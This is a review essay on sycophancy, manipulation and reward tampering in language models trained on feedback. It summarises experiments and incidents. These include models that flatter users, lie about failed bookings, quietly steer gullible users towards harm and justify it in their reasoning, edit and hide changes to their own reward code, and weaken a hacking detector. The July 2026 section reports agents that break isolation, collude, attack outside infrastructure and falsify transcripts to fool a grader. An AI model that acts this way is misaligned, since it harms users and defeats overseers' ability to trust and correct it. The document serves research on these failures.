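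Shapira and colleagues regard human bias as a reason to consider written rules or model judges, but a judge's written standards can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each of 20 values chosen as likely to cause this problem, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on a rubric that promoted the value and another on a rubric that promoted its opposite. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to promote the value agreed inappropriately more often. The average difference was only 2.95 percentage points, but it grew throughout training.

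Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they share any misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to every user who clicks a thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added that kind of rating to its rewards in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

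The update combined several changes, including better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of these staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of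 the tests required for release measured it.

The company therefore had to decide whether to act on the favourable numbers or on a few people's unease. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on user approval. If users liked flattery, it would raise the reward in training and then improve the test results too.

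After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the A/B results look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

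The case shows that ordinary release checks can miss sycophancy serious enough for a company to withdraw a model within days. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up reward while keeping the other changes.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

Researchers at Meta published a more controlled test that summer in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They changed the weight of a single user signal and measured the effect on live users. The signal was the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

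The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%, since it would otherwise have had few positive examples. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

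| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 19% to 37% for the larger increase and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats messages from the same user as independent.

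The helpfulness score fell by about 16% in the version with the highest weight on hearts. The score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences, so it measures help only indirectly. Still, hearts and the helpfulness score, both proxies for a good answer, moved in opposite directions. Replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The heart predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

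The goodbyes came from confusing cause and effect. People often leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned that farewells predict hearts, so the policy learned to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. Some high-scoring replies answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many of the follow-up questions that would have kept the conversation going.

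Goodbyes were an obvious symptom, but they probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message containing "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes, about 2% of all messages, would add about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the increase must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. That is harder to classify as a fault, because some users may really have liked it.

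Han and colleagues defend using such signals. In ordinary RLHF, annotators follow rules written by researchers and may want different things from the people who use the product. Heart reactions come from the users themselves, and in large numbers. Developers could also predict these reactions well enough to screen new versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But users may come back without being better off, and Han and colleagues don't claim that hearts measure true satisfaction.

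Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the reply also gets a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each reward model scored replies to a separate set of prompts, so the helpfulness model never scored the needless goodbyes that the policy wrote on prompts from the heart set. This constraint would apply both standards to the same reply, allowing a farewell at the end of a conversation and blocking one in the middle. The researchers didn't test it, and it would depend on the helpfulness model, which has its own errors that a policy could exploit.

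### Sycophancy in recent models

In the most recent broad measurements, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 3,298 test messages contains a claim that a good assistant should challenge or qualify, and some also use flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. A model judge labelled whether each reply agreed when it shouldn't have, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

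The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, depending on the model. The messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. They do show that the problem is harder for some developers to avoid than for others, and that some recent models almost never give in to such pressure in a single exchange.

The same 14 models became more agreeable when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message. The rate rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. OpenAI had similarly found in 2025 that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. The profiles in this test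 described invented people, and a real assistant's memory may be patchier and have less influence.

Models also agreed more often with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, the average agreement rate was 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when they did not.

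## When the agent changes the person who gives the feedback

Suppose an assistant fails to book a user's flight to New York. If it lies and says the booking succeeded, it gets a good rating because the user believes they have the flight they wanted. The assistant could instead ask whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather. If the user then drops the idea, the good rating comes from a change in what the user wants.

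A rough test for whether an agent has deceived a user or changed them is to imagine telling the user everything that happened and asking for a new rating. A deceived user would lower the rating, but a changed user might not. Changes in the user's mood, beliefs about the world or behaviour can all raise ratings. Influence isn't bad in itself, since teachers and therapists also succeed by changing people. But a rating given afterwards comes from the changed person, so it is poor evidence that the change was good.

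### How influence earns reward

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the reward when action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their evaluations. The reward becomes *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the agent's actions can change θ as well as *s*.

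If the person rates each step as it happens, training maximises

*R*_θ₀ + *R*_θ₁ + *R*_θ₂ + …,

where each term uses the person's cognitive state at that step. An agent can raise this total by doing better under the person's present standards, or by moving the person to a state in which high ratings are easier to get. The formula contains nothing about intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if the person's cognitive state develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, influence can be a side effect.

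In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently gives 10 points to each step when the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step when it shows him a theory. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and he then gives 100 points for another theory and −100 for being left alone, which would return him to his original state.

If the agent maximises reward over *H* steps (its horizon), leaving Bob alone earns 10*H* points, while showing him a theory every time earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1). Leaving him alone earns more over two steps (20 points against 0), but showing him theories earns more over three (100 against 30) and over any longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which the change in the person is permanent. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available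 without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon isn't a reliable defence, though. Clickbait gets attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Information about the user strengthens the incentive to manipulate because it helps the assistant predict whom a tactic will work on. Suppose a harmful reply earns 3 points more than a good reply from users who welcome it, and 5 points less from everyone else. The harmful reply earns more on average only if the chance that a user will welcome it exceeds 5/8, or 62.5%. If only 2% of users welcome it, the harmful reply earns less on average when the assistant knows nothing about the user. But if the assistant remembers that the user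 has a trait found in 90% of those who welcome the reply and only 1% of the others, the chance rises to about 65%, and the harmful reply earns more on average.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but warns that systems could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them.

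### Which preferences should count

If Bob's ratings change when he does, designers have to decide which ratings the system should try to raise. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| What the system does | Judged by Bob as he was at the start | Judged by Bob as he is at each step | Judged by Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always shows him theories | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

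Most people would probably trust Bob's original judgement. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same ratings. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even when she is tired. A rule based only on the ratings must treat Bob and Diana alike, so anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana is relying on something other than the ratings.

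A further example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that trusting a person's original wishes can also go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Result for Bob and Diana | Main weakness |
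|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | Influences both | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Influences both | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person had at the start | Leaves both alone | Resists later changes of mind, and makes Derek a poet |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves both alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and makes Derek a poet |
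| Those the person has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves both alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves both alone | Chooses clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Requires someone to decide which set is correct |
| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Leaves both alone | Often allows only inaction |

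Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles the rule that uses the person's final preferences, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them. The last rule in the table is their own proposal, and it permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept. But Bob's possible selves and Diana's possible selves each disagree completely among themselves.

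The first table adds up points from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale, and one could object to that. If his original self cares so much about not becoming a believer, perhaps that self's score should be −10,000. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and the ratings give no basis for deciding where to stop. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make moral judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without settling the question.

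### The precedent of recommender systems

Systems that recommend videos and posts faced this problem before chatbots did. They usually learn from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, by users whom earlier recommendations may already have changed. This corresponds to the first of the eight rules. Williams and colleagues cite earlier empirical work that found recommenders have incentives to influence users in problematic ways.

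*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that training a recommender directly on users' feedback reduces reward hacking because the feedback reflects what users really prefer. In a live test on a deployed video recommender, reinforcement learning from direct feedback increased viewing time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% when it used a reward model's predictions. Direct feedback does remove the reward model's errors, but a recommender can also increase viewing time by making people want to watch more, and a test that measures viewing time cannot distinguish this from better recommendations.

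The same uncertainty applies to an assistant, since a user's next question may partly reflect its previous answers. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that assistants may form a tighter feedback loop than social media feeds. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, whereas an assistant can write a new reply to the user's latest objection, ask a question that draws out more information, and carry what it learns into the next session. They also warn against assuming that repeated use is harmful, since one study of adolescents found that social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest.

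### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot trains repeatedly on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round:

1. The policy talks to simulated users in new situations.
2. A model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
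3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The policy trains on these examples, and the next round begins.

The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

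| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking help | A request that fails because of an error the user cannot see | Claim success, ignore the error or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on risky acts | Uncertainty about whether to try something, such as smoking | Omit the dangers, so that more users try it |
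| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught. Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

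Much of this is flattery or concealment, but the agent changes the user most clearly when it discourages bookings or advises on risky acts. In the advice setting, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the reply. Users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the policy earned reward by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both this arrangement and a booking tool that consistently fails are unrealistic.

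In theory, manipulation should become more effective over longer conversations. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, the researchers saw no significant increase compared with one or two turns. They attributed this to unstable training, so the prediction remains untested in this setting.

### Finding the few users who reward harm

Some people with a gambling problem probably wouldn't reward encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. One kind, which they called gameable, gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the harmful urge, and the other preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the policy received notes from previous sessions, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

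Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the policy learned to encourage harm among them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. A policy that tells the two groups apart can earn high reward from both, which it could not do if it treated everyone the same.

The policy could learn whom to target even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of each kind of user, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups. The policy learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

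In another version, the policy had no notes and both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so it could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Removing the stored notes therefore made the targeting less accurate but did not stop it, and exposed more of the other users to harm.

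### Why standard tests and simple fixes fell short

The researchers gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, any difference from the original model disappeared. The test questions resemble conversations with ordinary users, with whom the model had learned to behave well. But some harmful behaviour did carry over to new situations. For instance, a model trained to give advice on risky acts also lied consistently about bookings.

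Williams and colleagues tried the most obvious remedy, which was to continue safety training, by drawing up to 75% of the training data from public datasets of good and bad replies. This did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's test scores, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction, a written constitution and a five-point scale of harm. Another version kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the remaining harm had two causes.

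When tasks involved bookings or risky acts, the judge missed subtle steering. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The policy stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The policy replied that watching subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that this advice was a way of avoiding a bad rating.

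In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the policy still became harmful. One possible explanation is that, among the borderline conversations that remained, the more encouraging replies still got better ratings. Each update would then have made the policy more encouraging, until it wrote replies that the judge would have rejected. If so, removing every clearly harmful example is not enough when the ratings of the remaining ones still favor more harmful replies.

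Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because blocking one form of manipulation leaves the reward for manipulating in place. The booking results fit the comparison well, but they don't show that every filter would fail, since the judge was a small model from 2024 and a stronger one might detect the steering.

### Reasoning that justifies the harm

Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were gameable. They then asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, to see how it explained its behaviour. The training had not involved written reasoning, but it changed the model's reasoning as well as its replies.

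In one case, a man addicted to methamphetamine was afraid of losing his job because of exhaustion and asked whether to take a small dose. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that its duty was to make him feel worthy and hopeful and that the drug was the way to do this. It then told him to take it. When the notes described him as willing to consider alternatives, it recognised the danger of a relapse. When asked directly, the model answered that recommending drug use could never be excusable.

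The researchers call this RL-induced motivated reasoning, after people's habit of justifying what they already want to do. The model's written reasoning occasionally contained openly harmful aims, but it nearly always described the model's actions as intended to benefit the user. Someone who checked this reasoning for bad intent would therefore often find expressions of concern for the user.

The evidence about what the model was trying to do is weaker. The researchers had pressed it to keep asking why it held each of its goals, because otherwise it gave only vague reasons. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect the process that produces its reply. The reasoning clearly changed, but the new reasoning could be a justification produced alongside the harmful advice rather than its cause.

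### Would real users reward such behaviour?

All the users in the experiment were simulated. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct both played the users and served as the starting point for the policy, so the policy may have partly exploited the quirks of a closely related model. The simulated users also gave the ratings their instructions called for, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward harmful advice.

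Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of such people. All users have limits as judges, but some also want approval for what they already plan to do, and a few may reward harmful replies on purpose. Given the result with 2% of users, this is a good answer to the claim that most people are too sensible to be affected. But the reply depends on these users rewarding harm consistently, and on something in the conversation or the notes setting them apart.

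Later evidence from real conversations supports part of the reply. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for responses that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

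Some real users therefore approve of replies that may harm them, although people who choose to leave ratings may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also found that some users sent personal messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused any of these replies.

The closest live test of such training is Meta's experiment with heart reactions, where the most obvious side effect was that the chatbot said goodbye needlessly. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. This created a pressure towards harm. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counter this pressure. They didn't look for targeted manipulation of a small group, which could easily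 go unnoticed in averages over a million messages.

### How far conversations move people

Persuasion experiments give some idea of how much a chatbot can influence people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and some of this second group ended the study with one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

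The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who saw the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. The underlying models were able to persuade, since they moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate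 test with open conversations.

These results are evidence against the idea that a company could easily change people's politics through passing remarks. They are weaker evidence about manipulation that a model learns from feedback. This chatbot followed fixed instructions and had no reward from which to learn which approach worked on which person. It also had to wait for a chance to raise a subject that few people had asked about. Feedback training acts on whatever the user has already brought up, such as a booking or an urge to gamble. It can also reward pushing people towards something they already want, which is probably easier than arguing against their opinions. The change in the user only has to last until they give a rating, which may be a few seconds later.

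Ratings might discourage some kinds of persuasion. Compared with people who had the ordinary version throughout, those in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by about 0.11). Velez and colleagues also took opening messages from the covert conversations and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instructions. A public reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion.

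## When the agent interferes with the scoring process

Reward tampering targets the grader, its inputs or its records, whereas flattery, concealment and persuasion work by influencing the judge's opinion. An inflated self-grade is the simplest case, because the designers already let the agent set its own score. In most systems, the agent would first have to find a way to change the score. Much of the evidence on whether agents tamper with rewards comes from coding tasks graded by a program.

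### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imagined device that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program this "delusion box" to replace anything it would otherwise observe, including its reward. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

The agent may be unsure whether it has such a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r̄* the average reward that honest work earns if the box exists. Trying the box is then worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, which generously assumes that honest work would earn full marks in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

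*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

The agent needs to be about 56% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.2, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. As with self-grades, the incentive to interfere is strongest on tasks the agent does badly.

Replacing the reward with a fixed goal doesn't help if the agent uses its own observations to check whether it has met the goal. An assistant whose goal was to see a message of thanks could use the box to show itself one. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent built to predict its observations would also use the box, to make those observations predictable. Only one of their four designs, an agent that seeks new knowledge, avoids using the box constantly, because the box gives it no new information about the world.

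They also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best policy in these environments for a reward-maximising agent with a box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The reward-maximising agent can give itself full reward for as long as it keeps running, so it can lose reward only if its code is changed. These are idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The argument shows which policy would maximise reward, but leaves open whether training produces agents that follow it.

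### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues, who distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, illustrate both in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the designers want it to bring only diamonds to a goal area. At each step, the reward is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area),

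where each setting is either +1 or −1. By mistake, the diamond setting starts at −1 and the rock setting at +1. Both become correct if the agent visits the user, but the agent can also flip either one by stepping on a particular square. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. Once everything is in place, each step earns:

| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
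|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both values to +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives chooses the last row. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering, because the designers were relying on the user to correct the mistake. If the reward function learns from human feedback, interfering with that feedback is tampering too.

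In the second version, the agent cannot change the settings, but it can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It sees four squares at a time, so it covers all four with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. The agent and the reward function share the camera, which limits this tampering somewhat because the pictures hide things the agent may need to see. Everitt and colleagues point out that this limit disappears when the two have separate views. An assistant is usually in that position, because its judge reads a transcript or a report, which the assistant can falsify without losing any information it needs for its own work.

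### Finding an exploit by accident or on purpose

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. This definition describes the agent's situation, which the agent need not understand.

Some exploits are easy to find by accident. In a 1954 experiment that Everitt and colleagues cite, rats could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains by pressing a button, and they came to press it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. A rat could discover the effect with one accidental press, without understanding how it worked. By contrast, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a specific sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score, but random play would almost never produce the sequence. If a policy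 tampers by chance once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of containing an example to reinforce.

A model that reasons about its grader doesn't have to discover tampering by accident. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. Such a model might tamper the first time it had the chance, in a situation that training never included.

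### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested for that kind of leap in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model, now obsolete, on a series of tasks in which the gaming became steadily more serious. The model first agreed with users' political views, then used flattery in tasks with tools, and then altered a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

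The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 0.14%, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Retraining the model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

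This is the most direct evidence linking judged helpfulness to tampering, since the series began with telling users what they wanted to hear. However, the setting was artificial because the researchers had put the reward code within the model's reach. Even then, the model almost always left the code alone.

Anthropic's next major study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat the automatic tests and then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. Summarising the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom write that models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave more broadly. Without being trained to do so, they cooperated with malicious users, pretended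 to share their developers' aims and, when asked to work on the study's own code, tried in 12% of attempts to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, then trained a much larger Anthropic model on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing the target as real. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

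The model's written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. The model appeared well aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, so its misbehaviour seems to have been narrower than that of the 2025 model. It was also harder to detect, because ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic reported the same difficulty after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, saying its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

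### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation tried to learn how it scored them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been understanding the scorer, more than stealing answers. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. The agents were trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not set it up.

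The agents' plans fell into both of Everitt and colleagues' categories. Some agents tried to change the scorer's inputs by falsifying transcripts or replacing the programs they were meant to attack. Others looked for ways to alter the grading. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false tool outputs, all in small tests. The agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by July 13, the end of the period that the investigation covered.

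Accidental discovery poorly explains why agents did work aimed at an imagined grader. Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain everything either, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR found that agents knew the attack was outside their assignment and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse most of the material. Their remit did not include how training had produced this behaviour. Qi and colleagues, whose model behaved similarly in a simulation of the incident, tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible cause.

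### How cheating spreads between agents

The agents in July shared their methods deliberately, but cheating can also spread when one agent builds on another's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on programming problems. All four learned to submit code that tricked the testing software into reporting a pass. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check. In their written reasoning, two of the models hid or disguised about 30% of their cheats, and the other two hid or disguised nearly all of theirs.

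Hu and colleagues then gave other agents, which had not been trained to cheat, samples of a cheating model's code from different problems. The agents used the samples as references when writing their own programs. With one of the cheating models as the source, these shares of their submissions were cheats:

| Agent given the samples | With 3 samples | With 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
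| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A model with only 14 billion parameters could therefore lead much stronger ones to cheat. It probably helped that this source hid its cheat in a file that looked like part of an ordinary test setup. A second source used a command that had no obvious purpose in a solution, and other agents copied it much less often. With ten samples from the second source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 18.6% of submissions.

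When agents passed code along a chain, honest solutions generally made cheating less common. On hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating often continued after its original source had left. In one set of chains, cheating increased from agent to agent, and the justifications written into the code became more frequent and more persuasive. A model judge reading that code would be exposed to the same justifications.

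Cheating can also distort how agents work together. Hu and colleagues found that an agent assigning tasks to others could come to favour the ones that cheated, without cheating itself. Cheats could also survive when the system pooled several candidate programs to settle on a final one. Code review, by the coder or by a separate agent, reduced the number of cheats that got through, but the separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions.

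### Persistence and differences between models

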